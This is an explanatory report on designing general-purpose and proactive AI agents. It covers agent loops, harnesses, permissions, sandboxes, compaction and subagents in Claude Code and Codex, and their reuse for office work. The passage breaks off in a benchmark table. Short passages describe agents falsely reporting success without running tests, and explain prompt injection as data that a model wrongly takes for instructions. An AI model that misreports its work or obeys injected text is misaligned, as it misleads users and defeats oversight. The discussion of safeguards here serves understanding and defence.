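# Design patterns for general-purpose and proactive AI agents

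## What general-purpose and proactive agents are

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step. The model takes in and returns text, and software around it carries out the actions it requests, such as opening files, searching the web, running programs and sending messages. Programmers were the first large group to use such agents. In 2026 several companies reused the designs for office work and errands, and for agents that start work without waiting for a request.

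The word "agent" has never had a single meaning in computer science. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, which would include a thermostat. People who build on language models use the word more narrowly. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

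### One task through the loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the text file that introduces a software project. Codex sends the model a much longer text, the prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of tools, notes on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. Tools are actions the model can request by name, such as running commands on the user's computer.

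The model first responds with a request to run the command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which can now use the README to choose its next step. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call. In Bolin's example, this message is about a diagram of the client/server architecture, and the user replies that the bike shed is missing. That reply starts a new turn, whose prompt includes everything that came before.

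Codex has to resend the history because the model keeps nothing between calls. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a model alone is not an agent because, at a minimum, it lacks memory to carry state from one call to the next and tools to act with.

The prompt grows with every step, but it must fit within the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a turn can fill it. Codex then uses compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In its glossary for Claude Code, a rival coding agent, Anthropic warns that instructions the user gave only in conversation may be lost in the summary. This hardly matters for a ten-minute repair, but an agent that runs for days might lose an instruction not to write to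 a particular client. Another way to save room is to give a bounded task to a subagent, a separate agent with its own context window that returns only a summary to the main agent.

The model receives the README's contents and the user's request in the same prompt, which makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a way for a third party to mislead the model from inside the conversation. The attack works because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

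### The harness

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It consists of the loop, the tools, the memory, the permissions and the code that assembles what the model sees. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The word also has an older use, for software that runs a model through test tasks and scores the results.

de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, compares the model to a draught horse and the harness to the tack that ties it to the cart, and then gives a stricter test. A harness needs a loop, tools, management of the context window, and some control that acts while the work is going on. He argues for each by taking it away. Without the loop the system answers once and stops. Without tools it can neither inspect nor change anything outside its own text. If nothing manages the context, old output piles up and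 buries what the model needs. Without control, an agent can report a success that never happened and nobody will notice. Multiple agents, extra training and a user interface are all optional on his account.

De Macedo insists that the control must not depend on the model's obedience, so an instruction to be honest does not qualify. The two kinds of control that matter most here are verifiers and permission rules. A verifier, such as a test suite, checks whether a result is right without relying on the model's own opinion. A permission rule is a setting that allows an action, forbids it, or makes the agent ask first.

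De Macedo wrote his four conditions with coding agents in mind, but none of them refers to programming. A loop, a set of tools and a managed context window work for invoices as well as for software. The verifier may not transfer as easily, because a program has tests to pass but a sales forecast or a tactful email has nothing comparable. A harness that moves from code to office work may therefore lose its best control.

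### Breadth, initiative and autonomy

Agents vary independently in how broad their work is, who starts a run, and how much they may do without approval. People often conflate these differences when they call an agent "more autonomous".

A general-purpose agent is meant for many kinds of computer work, not just one trade such as programming. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality and autonomy as separate dimensions. One of the systems they profile, Waymo's driverless car, drives through traffic without a human driver but can do nothing else.

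*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without user involvement. It grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its running example is a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent summarizes reports on demand. As a collaborator, the user splits the plan with the agent, and each works on a share. As a consultant, the user comments on a plan that the agent draws up and carries out, and may be unable to take over the work directly. The model and tools are the same throughout, which illustrates the paper's claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

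It can even be a setting, as in the terminal version of Claude Code, where a keystroke cycles through modes. In one mode, the agent may investigate and propose changes but not edit the source files. In another, a second model reviews the agent's actions, and the agent runs most of them without asking the user.

An agent takes initiative when it starts work without a user message, triggered instead by an event, such as an arriving email, or by a set time. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) lists the authority to initiate a task separately from the authority to execute one, but combines these with two other kinds of authority into a single scale of five autonomy levels. This scale suits a gradual handover of work from people to machines, but works less well for an agent that is allowed to start many tasks and not to finish any on its own.

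An agent can take initiative with almost no autonomy. Even at the operator level, the lowest on their scale, Feng and colleagues allow the agent to suggest search queries unasked when the user opens a browser, provided it executes nothing until the user approves. They also describe a highly autonomous but very narrow agent, which has a calculator as its only tool and runs all day in the background of an application without supervision. An agent that has many tools but stops to request feedback is broader and less autonomous.

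Claude Duet, which Anthropic unveiled in October 2026 as a limited preview, has high breadth and initiative. It connects to more than 6,000 outside services, and according to Rooprai, in *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, it raises matters that need attention without waiting for a prompt. Its autonomy depends on the action. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that users must approve each purchase, that Duet cannot trade stocks even with approval, and that an automated reviewer approves other actions.

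### What makes an agent proactive

A proactive agent decides for itself whether and when to offer help or act. Writers often use "proactive" more loosely. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that people call plain reminders and recommendation systems proactive, although these work quite differently from systems that anticipate a user's goals.

The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) offers a definition that can be used to classify such cases. An intervention is proactive if it meets four conditions. First, the agent itself adds something that the user's request or a preset rule had not already settled. This may be an occasion for help, the moment to give it, a subgoal, a question or an action in the outside world. Second, the agent had a real alternative, such as keeping silent. Third, it chose based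 on its estimate of what the user wants, the current situation and the consequences. Fourth, its aim includes a benefit that the user would endorse or that serves the shared task. Choosing the wording or the search route for something the user has already requested does not count.

A timer is the simplest example of a system that initiates an interaction without being proactive, because the user chose when it would go off. An alert that a protocol requires is not proactive either, because the system cannot choose to stay silent. An agent can, however, be proactive after the user has spoken. Given a vague request to sort out a trip to Lisbon, an agent that weighs asking for the dates against guessing them is making a proactive decision in this sense.

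Suppose an agent that watches a calendar finds that its user's flight lands after a client meeting begins. Tang and colleagues give the agent four options at each such moment.

- It can stay silent, which has no visible effect and leaves it free to keep watching and step in later.
- It can ask, to learn a goal, a fact or a preference, or to obtain permission: should the meeting move?
- It can assist, by offering something the user may reject, such as a draft note to the client.
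- It can act, by moving the meeting itself.

The survey cautions against reading this order as a ladder of rising autonomy. A question takes the user's attention. A draft leaves the user in control but influences their choice, and people may come to rely on drafts too much. Acting saves the most effort but raises problems of permission, how to undo mistakes and who is responsible for them. Timing matters as much as content, since a good answer at a bad moment can do more harm than good. The agent has to decide whether the best permitted intervention is worth more than waiting.

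In this scheme, "permitted" is a hard condition that no expected benefit can override. The scope of a task is the set of actions, data and purposes that the user has authorized. Tang and colleagues require the system to keep a verified record of this scope and forbid the agent to infer permission from the user's behaviour, so a user who accepted the last five suggestions has not authorized a sixth. When authorization is unknown, the agent may ask the user but may not act on the outside world.

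Long-term memory is not part of the definition of a proactive agent. An agent may not need it to warn someone about an immediate hazard, and a system that searches years of records only when told to is still reactive.

Zargham and colleagues define proactivity differently from Tang. They draw on organizational psychology, where proactive behaviour is self-initiated and aimed at changing the future. A question about travel dates would hardly qualify by that standard. Tang's definition seems better for comparing agents, because one can usually establish whether a rule had already fixed the action and whether the agent was allowed to stay silent. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the agent weighed the consequences.

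### Proactive and ambient agents

An ambient agent runs in the background and starts in response to events or on a schedule, whether or not it makes proactive decisions. Harrison Chase popularized the term in *Introducing ambient agents* (2025), written for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Chase argues that chat limits how much work a person can hand over, because a chatbot does nothing until someone opens a window and types, and it holds one conversation at a time. Ambient agents respond to a stream of events, and several can run at once. Chase says they need not be fully autonomous, and he expects many to come back to a person with questions or with actions for review.

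An agent can be ambient, proactive, or both. One that runs whenever an invoice arrives and files it under a fixed rule is ambient, but it makes no proactive decisions. A coding agent is proactive without being ambient if it interrupts a requested repair to report a second fault that nobody mentioned. Duet can be both, since it checks accounts every few hours on a schedule and contacts the user only if it decides that something needs approval or attention. If its morning briefing arrives every day regardless, sending it involves no proactive decision, though choosing what to include may.

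### From coding to unprompted work

Coding came first because a coding agent can run what it writes. Willison calls code execution the defining capability, since the agent can try a program, read the error and try again until the software demonstrably works. Programmers also have test suites to check the result, and most other trades have no equivalent. Coding agents can do other work too. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the product can help with anything a person can do from the command line, including writing documents and researching topics. The case for agents that act without a prompt was partly about users. At a company event covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*, Altman argued that most people do not know how to use AI systems well and find new ways of working hard to learn, so an agent should run constantly in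 the background and find ways to be useful. Altman has a product to sell, and competition explains the interest in proactive agents at least as much. Meta's Muse agent drew millions of downloads and excited investors, OpenAI launched its always-on Dots in September 2026, and Anthropic followed with Duet a month later. Altman also told the audience that the cost of AI had become "a huge issue" for customers, and an agent that keeps checking for things to do uses computing power even when it finds nothing to report.

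## Claude Code and Codex: how a coding agent works

Suppose a small hotel has its own booking program, which charges guests for an extra night if they leave on the last day of a month. The hotel's programmer opens Claude Code or Codex in the program's folder, describes the fault in a sentence and asks for a fix. The model has never seen this program, and it can learn about the code and change it only through the harness.

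OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex, so anyone can read how its harness works. Anthropic does not publish the source of Claude Code, but a copy began to circulate in March 2026. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) bases its account of Claude Code on that copy, so the account may be out of date. It also covers ten other systems, most of them in releases from July 2026. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) covers thirteen open-source coding agents and leaves out Claude Code because its source is not public.

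### The request and the project's instructions

Before the model sees the request, the harness looks for instruction files, which are notes that programmers keep with a project. The hotel's file might contain the command that runs the tests and a rule never to touch the folder of old invoices. Claude Code looks for files named CLAUDE.md, and Codex for files named AGENTS.md. Codex joins the files it finds from the project's top folder down to the current folder, so the most specific notes come last.

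That second line works only if the model follows it. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, which he checked against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, Soldani (2026) separates four layers of control: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing, and isolation by the operating system. Instructions are advice, and software enforces the other three. He calls confusion between the layers the most common cause of loss of control. Barbaste and colleagues found such confusion in OpenCode, a popular open-source agent. OpenCode tells its model that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but the code contains no such check. If the old invoices matter, the programmer should also protect them with a permission rule.

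The makers of six of the eleven systems also tell the model, in very similar words, not to add features or tidy up code beyond the request. In the hotel's case, this should stop a one-line repair from becoming a new pricing module. OpenAI had dropped this rule from its newest Codex prompts by July. Barbaste and colleagues think newer models have learned this rule and need fewer reminders. That is plausible, but they compared prompts and did not measure whether the models behave better.

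### Finding and changing the code

The model starts by calling a text search tool, perhaps with the word "nights". The tool returns every line that contains the word, with file names. The model then calls another tool to read the most promising file. The file contains a function that counts nights, with a special case for month ends.

This is keyword search, and all the coding agents in the eleven-system study rely on it or something close to it. None of them searches code with embeddings, numerical representations that let software find passages by meaning, although other products built on language models often use them. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that an index of embeddings would go stale as the code changes, and that names and file paths already give the model exact things to look for. Aider, one of the older agents, also uses a ranked map of the functions in a project.

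Claude Code can run several searches and reads at once, but it runs edits and shell commands one at a time because two edits to the same file could conflict.

To change the function, the model gives Claude Code the exact passage to replace and the new text. The edit succeeds only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Codex instead takes a patch, a block of text in a fixed format that lists the lines to remove and add. With strict matching, a model that misremembers the file gets an error and can read the file again, whereas a more tolerant tool might put the change in the wrong place. Nous Research accepts that risk. Its assistant Hermes, which also writes code, tries nine ways of matching, from exact to approximate. Mistral instead switched its agent, Vibe, to exact matching between April and July 2026.

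### Permission to run the tests

The agent now needs to run the hotel's test suite, which it does through the shell, a text interface for running any program on the computer. The shell can also be used to delete a folder or upload it to a stranger. A harness can limit this danger with permission rules, which apply before a command starts, or with a sandbox, which restricts the command while it runs.

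In Codex, a permission rule covers every command that begins with certain words. Whoever writes a rule can include examples of commands it should and should not cover. Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule, which catches rules that cover more than intended. Claude Code first applies fixed rules and hooks, which are small programs that users attach to events such as the start of a tool call. A second model may then review the action, a mechanism that Codex has since added too. If these steps don't settle whether to allow the action, the user sees a dialog.

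Good rules for shell commands are hard to write because the same command can take many forms. OpenCode therefore parses each command. A user who chooses "always allow" for one Git commit approves later commits but not every other Git command. Hermes strips out common disguises before comparing a command with its list of dangerous ones. It also blocks twelve kinds of command, such as erasing a whole disk, even for users who switch off all approvals.

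A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is worded. On Linux, Codex runs the command in a restricted view of the machine, where it can write only to permitted folders and may have no network access. On Macs and Windows, Codex uses other mechanisms to similar effect. Even inside a writable project, it protects the folders that hold the version history and its own settings, so a command cannot erase that history or loosen the rules for later commands. In the March copy of Claude Code, the sandbox was off unless the user turned it on. With a sandbox, the hotel's programmer can let the tests run without approving them each time, because a bad script could do little damage outside the project folder.

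Five of the eleven systems have no built-in sandbox, so every command runs with the user's full rights unless the user adds protection. One reason for leaving it out is that a sandbox that works on several operating systems takes thousands of lines of code. The developer of Pi, a deliberately small agent, also reasonably argues that users would mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary.

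### Tests and the decision to stop

Suppose forty tests pass and one fails because the monthly revenue report relied on the same miscount and somebody had adjusted its figures to fit. The failure message gives the model the expected and actual numbers.

The basic loop doesn't require the model to run the tests, so the model could edit the function, report success and end its turn. Some harnesses guard against this. In Hermes, if the model has changed code and produced no fresh evidence that it works, the harness treats the model's final answer as another step instead of ending the turn. Aider checks the code after each edit and sends any errors back to the model, up to three times by default.

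An agent can also fail to stop. OpenHands, another open-source system, checks for five patterns of repetition, and OpenCode prompts the user to decide what to do after three identical tool calls in a row. Barbaste and colleagues found no such automatic check in Claude Code or Codex.

A test suite covers only what somebody thought to test, and the gaps matter more as work goes on. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) reconstructs the development history of seven open-source projects as 98 goals, many of which depend on earlier ones. Agents had to build each new goal on their own previous code, including its faults. The score rewards new features that work and penalizes damage to old ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%, while frontier models score more than 80% on isolated tasks. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they also broke earlier ones, and errors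 accumulated faster than the agents could repair them. Runs went better when the agent explored the code first and tested with discipline, while blind trial and error did about as much harm as not testing. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the figures have probably changed, but the problem is general because an agent builds new features on code that still contains the faults its tests missed.

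### Handing a search to a subagent

After the test fails, the agent needs to know what else in the program uses the night count. It may have to read thirty files that it will never need again, so it can give the search to a subagent and get back a short list. Barbaste and colleagues observe that coding agents use subagents mostly for this kind of exploration and much less to write code in parallel.

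Some coding agents can copy the parent agent's conversation into a subagent's context window. Codex can give a subagent the whole conversation so far, only the last few turns, or none of it. When it copies history, it keeps the user's messages and the agent's final answers but leaves out the tool calls and reasoning in between. Claude Code can copy the parent's context too, partly to save money, because model providers charge less for a prompt that begins with text they have recently processed. Hermes starts its subagents with only a description of the task.

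Whether a subagent should inherit the conversation depends on its job. Inheriting it gives the subagent the user's goals but also the parent's assumptions. Those assumptions hardly matter for the search through thirty files, but they do matter if the programmer wants a second opinion on the fix. Soldani warns that a carelessly created subagent may inherit the conversation it was supposed to audit independently.

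Claude Code keeps a background subagent's text separate from its parent's, and also gives the subagent its own copy of the parent's record of file contents and its own record of which actions the harness has allowed or refused. If the user stops the parent, the subagent stops too, but stopping the subagent leaves the parent running. Both share the same files on disk unless the harness creates a worktree, a second working copy of the project with the same version history.

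A subagent should not be able to do anything its parent is not allowed to do. In Codex, a subagent runs under the parent's sandbox and command rules. Hermes gives it only tools that the parent has and withholds six of them, so it cannot, for example, question the user or start its own subagents. In OpenCode, it inherits the parent's prohibitions but not its approvals. Mistral Vibe is the most restrictive and allows only one kind of subagent, a read-only explorer.

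A Claude Code subagent can work in the foreground, where the user can still see its permission dialogs, or in the background while the main conversation continues. The harness turns these dialogs off for background subagents. A background subagent can still do whatever the fixed rules and the reviewing model allow, but the harness refuses any action that would have needed the user's answer. The subagent then has to find another way or leave the matter to its parent.

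The reason seems to be that a permission dialog only works if someone is following the work and can answer right away. A background subagent may need approval while the user is busy with something else or away, and five subagents could raise five questions about work the user hasn't seen. Waiting for an answer could hang the job for hours, and approving requests automatically would make the permission rule pointless, so the harness refuses them. OpenCode also rejects every approval request in runs that nobody is watching. An agent that starts work unprompted usually runs unattended, so its user has to set its permissions in advance.

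### When the context window fills

By now the prompt contains search results, several files and two long test logs. If the fix takes much longer, the harness has to shorten the prompt, which is called compaction. The thirteen-agent study counts seven compaction strategies, and the main ones differ in what they remove from the prompt.

| Strategy | Example | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | mini-SWE-agent, a research agent of about 100 lines | Nothing at first, but the run cannot continue once the window is full |
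| Cut off the oldest messages | A category in Rombaut's scheme | The original request and early decisions, unless the harness protects them |
| Remove old tool outputs | OpenCode, as an option | Evidence for earlier conclusions; the agent can read a file again, but an old test log may be gone |
| Summarize near the limit | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Exact wording, and any detail the summarizing model considered minor |
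| Update one running summary | OpenCode, Pi | The same, and an error in one summary can carry over into the next |
| Summarize, then start a linked session | Hermes | The same from immediate view, but the full text remains searchable |

Summarizing near the limit is the most common approach, used in some form by seven of the eleven systems. Claude Code starts when the conversation comes within about 13,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the usable limit. It removes images, has the model summarize the conversation, and inserts a marker where the old text ended. Then it puts up to five files back into the prompt.

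This last step works because the files still exist on disk, word for word. A remark made only in conversation has no such copy. If the summary omits the programmer's warning that invoices already sent to guests must not change, the model may change last year's invoices when it fixes the function, and the tests will still pass because none of them checks for this.

Developers have tried several ways to lose less information when an agent summarizes its conversation. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back next to the summary, which protects the original goal but takes up some space. OpenCode has its model fill in fixed headings, such as the objective, the state of the work and the next step, and keeps the last two turns intact. Google's Gemini CLI starts much earlier, when the conversation fills half the context window, and keeps the most recent 30% verbatim. OpenHands once offered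 ten methods and now has only one that summarizes, which suggests that most of them were not worth maintaining. Rombaut and Barbaste et al. read source code but ran no comparisons, so their work doesn't show which method loses the least.

### The finished change

The tests pass, and the agent reports that it has removed the special case and corrected the revenue report. The programmer can check this with Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, which shows the differences between the old files and the new ones. Here they amount to perhaps a dozen lines, which a person can read in a minute or two.

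If the change looks right, the programmer records it as a commit, a snapshot the project can always return to. Among the systems Barbaste and colleagues had examined by April 2026, every prompt that mentioned Git told the model not to commit unless asked. By July, this pattern no longer held. Mistral Vibe's prompt now explains how to commit, and OpenAI's newest prompts for Codex no longer mention committing. But no prompt in the study lets an agent push commits (send them to a shared server) on its own initiative. A stricter rule for pushing makes sense because a local commit is easy to reverse, whereas colleagues may start to build on a change once it is pushed.

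Git can restore only what somebody has committed, and an agent may make twenty edits between commits. Some harnesses therefore take their own snapshots, or checkpoints. OpenCode records the files at every step in a hidden second Git history, so the user can return both the files and the conversation to an earlier point. Mistral Vibe makes a checkpoint for each user message. Pi lets the user rewind the conversation but leaves the files unchanged, so the model's context could then fail to match what is on disk.

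No snapshot of a folder can undo effects outside it. If the hotel's test script sends real confirmation emails, the guests have them.

### What the two source-code studies found

Barbaste and colleagues chose their eleven systems for variety in design, maturity and market position. They took one agent from each of four model developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral) and seven open-source projects. One of the seven, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents, and they included it for contrast. Rombaut began with 22 candidates and kept those that were made for programming, had readable public source code and were not near-copies of one another. Six systems appear in both studies, so together the studies cover eighteen.

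The plain loop is the most common design. It is the main structure in nine of the eleven systems and in seven of Rombaut's thirteen. Rombaut identifies five building blocks: the loop itself; a cycle of generating, testing and repairing code; a plan followed by its execution; repeated attempts; and a search through a tree of possible changes. Eleven of his thirteen agents combine at least two. At one extreme, Agentless runs a fixed series of steps with no open-ended loop, generating 20 candidate fixes by default and picking one by majority vote. At the other, Moatless Tools scores alternative lines of work and returns to the more promising ones.

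Despite this variety, the agents can do much the same things. The number of tools ranges from none in Aider, where the user chooses the files, to 37 kinds of action in Moatless Tools, but every agent that gives the model control can read, search, edit and run code. This takes very little software. Mini-SWE-agent has one tool, the shell, and its reported benchmark results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The developers used different models, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the code in a product like Codex serves other purposes, such as safety, error recovery and the user interface.

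The studies disagree on some points. Rombaut finds that designs converge on edit formats and on how agents isolate the code they run, but diverge on compaction, on how they store their history and on whether they use several models. Barbaste and colleagues, however, count eight editing strategies and find isolation ranging from full sandboxes to none. The samples probably explain much of this disagreement, since many of Rombaut's agents were built to solve benchmark tasks automatically, while the other study includes more products that people run on their own machines. Sampling also limits how far another of Barbaste and colleagues' findings generalizes. None of their eleven systems runs on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangGraph, but Prometheus, one of Rombaut's thirteen, does.

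Agents share some design choices because their developers copied each other, so this agreement is weaker evidence that a design is good than if each team had reached it independently. Codex uses Claude Code's names for hook events almost word for word, and comments in Hermes's code credit OpenCode, Codex and others for particular ideas. Barbaste and colleagues also found, when they compared eight of their systems in April and July, that lists of features had changed within weeks, while the basic structure had stayed the same.

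### Four properties of programming

The hotel's bug was a convenient one for an agent, and most of the reasons have to do with programming itself.

Programmers keep their work as text, so the model can directly read what it is changing. The booking program, its tests and its instruction file are all plain text files. Keyword search, exact replacement and line-by-line comparison depend on the files being text. When a program's behaviour depends on something else, such as the layout of a page on a screen, a coding agent needs extra tools to see the result.

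The hotel's tests are verifiers that run in seconds, give the same answer no matter who runs them, and output text the model can use straight away. Somebody had to write them first, and they are never complete, as Deng and colleagues show. But an agent with even a mediocre test suite can find many of its own mistakes before a person has to.

A coding agent can act first and show its work afterwards because its changes are reversible. The programmer can usually undo a bad edit in a few minutes with one command. If every edit were final, the harness would have to ask before each one, and the agent would save the user much less effort. The restrictions on pushing apply at the point where changes become harder to undo.

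Finally, the environment can be isolated. A programmer can copy the whole project, run it without a network connection on made-up guests, and throw the copy away. Sandboxes depend on this, as do subagents that work in separate worktrees. DARS-Agent, one of the systems in Rombaut's study, takes isolation furthest. To try another approach, it resets its environment to a clean state and replays its earlier steps up to the point where the new approach diverges. Nobody can do that with the hotel's real inbox, because there is only one and guests keep writing to it while the agent works.

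## Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work: coding agents put to other work

Anthropic made Claude Code for programmers, but its own marketing staff started using it too. In *Claude Cowork*, an account of why it built its office agent, Anthropic says that non-technical teams chose Claude Code over the chat window because it could carry a job through many steps, such as building a small tool or searching a large set of data. Anthropic saw customers doing the same.

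Anthropic's first response was for developers. In September 2025, it renamed the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK. This software kit lets other programmers build on Claude Code's harness. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, staff were by then using the harness for research, video and note-taking, and it ran almost all of the company's major agents.

Cowork followed in January 2026, for people who don't program. The user chooses a folder and describes the result they want, and Claude makes a plan, then reads, edits and creates files in that folder. The Decoder reported that Cowork runs on the Agent SDK, so it has the same loop, subagents and compaction as Claude Code. At launch, Cowork mainly added a different user interface. Willison (2026) wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that Claude Code needed one because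 it was already a general agent disguised as a developer tool.

Anthropic later merged Cowork with ordinary chat, in September 2026 for individual Pro and Max subscribers and in October for large organizations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), every conversation now begins as a chat, and when a task needs code or files, Claude continues in a cloud environment that Anthropic manages. The work continues after the user closes the laptop. The desktop app can still reach folders and programs on the user's computer.

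OpenAI took a similar route with Codex. In April 2026 it released office agents that a team could build once and share. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* says that Codex powers them. ChatGPT Work followed in July, and The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* called it a direct answer to Cowork. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly Codex users, and more than 1 million people who use Codex for work outside software development.

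The two companies now divide their products in nearly the same way: each has one place for programming and another for both chat and office work. In ChatGPT the user still picks Chat or Work, whereas Claude switches between them automatically. Both products can run tasks on a schedule. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, ChatGPT Work can also start a task when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or there is activity on a code change in GitHub. Tasks triggered by these events make ChatGPT Work an ambient agent, though not necessarily a proactive one.

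OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work cut its finance team's month-end close and forecasting from days to hours. OpenAI doesn't give an error rate, which matters at least as much as speed in accounting.

### Files, a shell and generated code as general tools

Anthropic justifies reusing the harness by arguing that a programmer's tools are hardly specific to programming. Files hold the material and results of most computer work, the shell gives access to whatever software is installed, and the agent can write code for jobs that have no existing tool.

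The bookkeeper at the hotel from the previous section has a folder of 140 PDF invoices from suppliers and a list of March payments exported from the bank. The bookkeeper wants to know which invoices the hotel has paid.

The agent first lists the folder with a shell command. It converts a few invoices to text and finds that suppliers lay them out differently. It then writes a short Python script that pulls the supplier, invoice number, date and amount from every file into one table. On the first run, nine invoices come back without an amount. As a programmer would when fixing a bug, the agent opens those nine, sees that one supplier writes "Balance due" where the others write "Total", corrects the script and runs it again.

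A second script matches payments to invoices by supplier and amount. It leaves some payments unmatched, including one of €1,250 to the wine merchant, who has no invoice for that sum. The agent extends the script to try combinations of invoices and finds three from the merchant, for €400, €350 and €500, that add up to the payment. It then writes a spreadsheet with the matches, the remaining unmatched items and a note on anything it could not resolve. Anthropic advertises much the same job on its *Claude Cowork* product page, where the user comes back to a spreadsheet with variances flagged and a note on what didn't reconcile.

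If the model had read all 140 invoices and added up the figures without a script, it might have skipped a page or misread a sum, and nobody could have traced the error. A script applies the same rule to every invoice. The bookkeeper can run it again in April, and a colleague who knows Python can inspect it. Claude also writes Python scripts to create Excel, Word and PowerPoint files.

Some of the hotel's suppliers may post invoices only on a website behind a login, so the agent needs another way to get them. Claude first tries connectors, which are direct links to services such as Slack or Google Drive. If there is no connector, it uses a web browser, and as a last resort it looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic prefers this order because a direct link is faster and more precise than clicking through a screen. Screen control is still the least mature of the three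 methods, and Anthropic offered it to organizations only as a beta in November 2026, according to its *Release notes*.

### What carries over from coding

The bookkeeper's agent can check part of its work. Matched and unmatched payments must add up to the total on the bank statement, and they won't if the script has dropped a row. Accountants call this total a control total, and it works like a small test. But the totals will still agree if the script attaches a payment to the wrong invoice, which may happen if the laundry sent two invoices of €480 in March and the hotel has paid one of them.

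Most patterns from coding agents still work for office tasks, but less well, because each relies on a feature of programming that office work only partly shares.

| Coding pattern | Property of programming it relies on | What replaces that property elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Search by keyword, edit by exact replacement | The work is plain text | File converters, connectors, screenshots |
| Run the tests, read the error, try again | A verifier gives an answer in seconds | Control totals and other partial rules, a second model's opinion, a person's review |
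| Edit first and show the differences afterwards | Changes are reversible | Drafts and copies, with approval before the agent sends, pays or deletes |
| Let commands run freely in a sandbox | The environment can be copied and cut off | Access to chosen folders and accounts only; a live inbox or bank account has no disposable copy |
| Read the project's instruction file | The team already writes its conventions down | Standing instructions for a user or a folder, which somebody has to write first |
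| Send a subagent to search | Reading changes nothing, and the answer is short | Little needs replacing, since searching old email has the same two features |
| Compact the conversation | The exact text of the work is still on disk | Documents can be read again, but spoken or typed agreements need notes |

The missing verifier is the hardest to replace. Anthropic uses an email agent as its example of the SDK and suggests several checks for the agent's drafts. A rule can reject an invalid address or warn that the user has never written to the recipient before. A screenshot can show the model whether the formatting is right. A second model can judge whether the tone fits the user's earlier messages, though Anthropic says this is generally not very robust. A polite, well-formatted email could pass all of these checks and still promise a guest a refund the hotel doesn't owe.

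A sent email can't be taken back, and a payment may be just as final, so the agent has to ask before such a step. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), warned that Claude could delete local files if told to, and advised users to give very clear guidance. By December, Anthropic's product page said that any deletion needs the user's approval. ChatGPT Work also asks for approval of important actions. Users who speak to it on the web or a phone have to approve on the screen rather than by voice.

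The bookkeeper would gain little if she had to confirm every match. It makes more sense for the agent to finish everything reversible, such as the table, the matches and a draft payment list, and then ask her once before any money moves. That works for invoices because the irreversible step comes at the end, unlike in a long exchange with a guest, where every reply is irreversible.

### OpenHands-Versa, a coding agent with a browser

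Product launches give little evidence of how well a coding agent does at other work. Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*. They asked how few general tools OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, would need to do well at very different jobs, and named the resulting agent OpenHands-Versa.

OpenHands could already run commands, execute Python, edit text files and browse the web, though its browser showed the model pages only as text. Soni and colleagues made four changes to it.

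- The browser now also gives the model a screenshot, with a labelled box around each button, link and text field. To save room in the context window, the harness keeps only the latest page.
- The agent can query a search service directly. When it used Google or Bing through the browser, CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often blocked it.
- A converter turns PDFs, slides and other files into text with simple formatting. An agent can write code to read such files, but this is prone to bugs and may take several attempts.
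- Every ten steps, the harness asks the model to summarize its progress and plan what comes next.

They ran the same version of this agent on three benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that a general assistant might have to research, often across several websites and files. SWE-bench Multimodal consists of bugs in JavaScript projects, many reported with pictures. The Agent Company simulates a software firm with internal websites and colleagues played by language models. Its tasks cover areas such as project management and finance.

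| Benchmark | OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands-Versa, same model | OpenHands-Versa, Claude Sonnet 4 | Best earlier result from a reproducible system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37.21% | 51.16% | 51.16% | 49.83% (OpenDeepResearch, with OpenAI's o1) |
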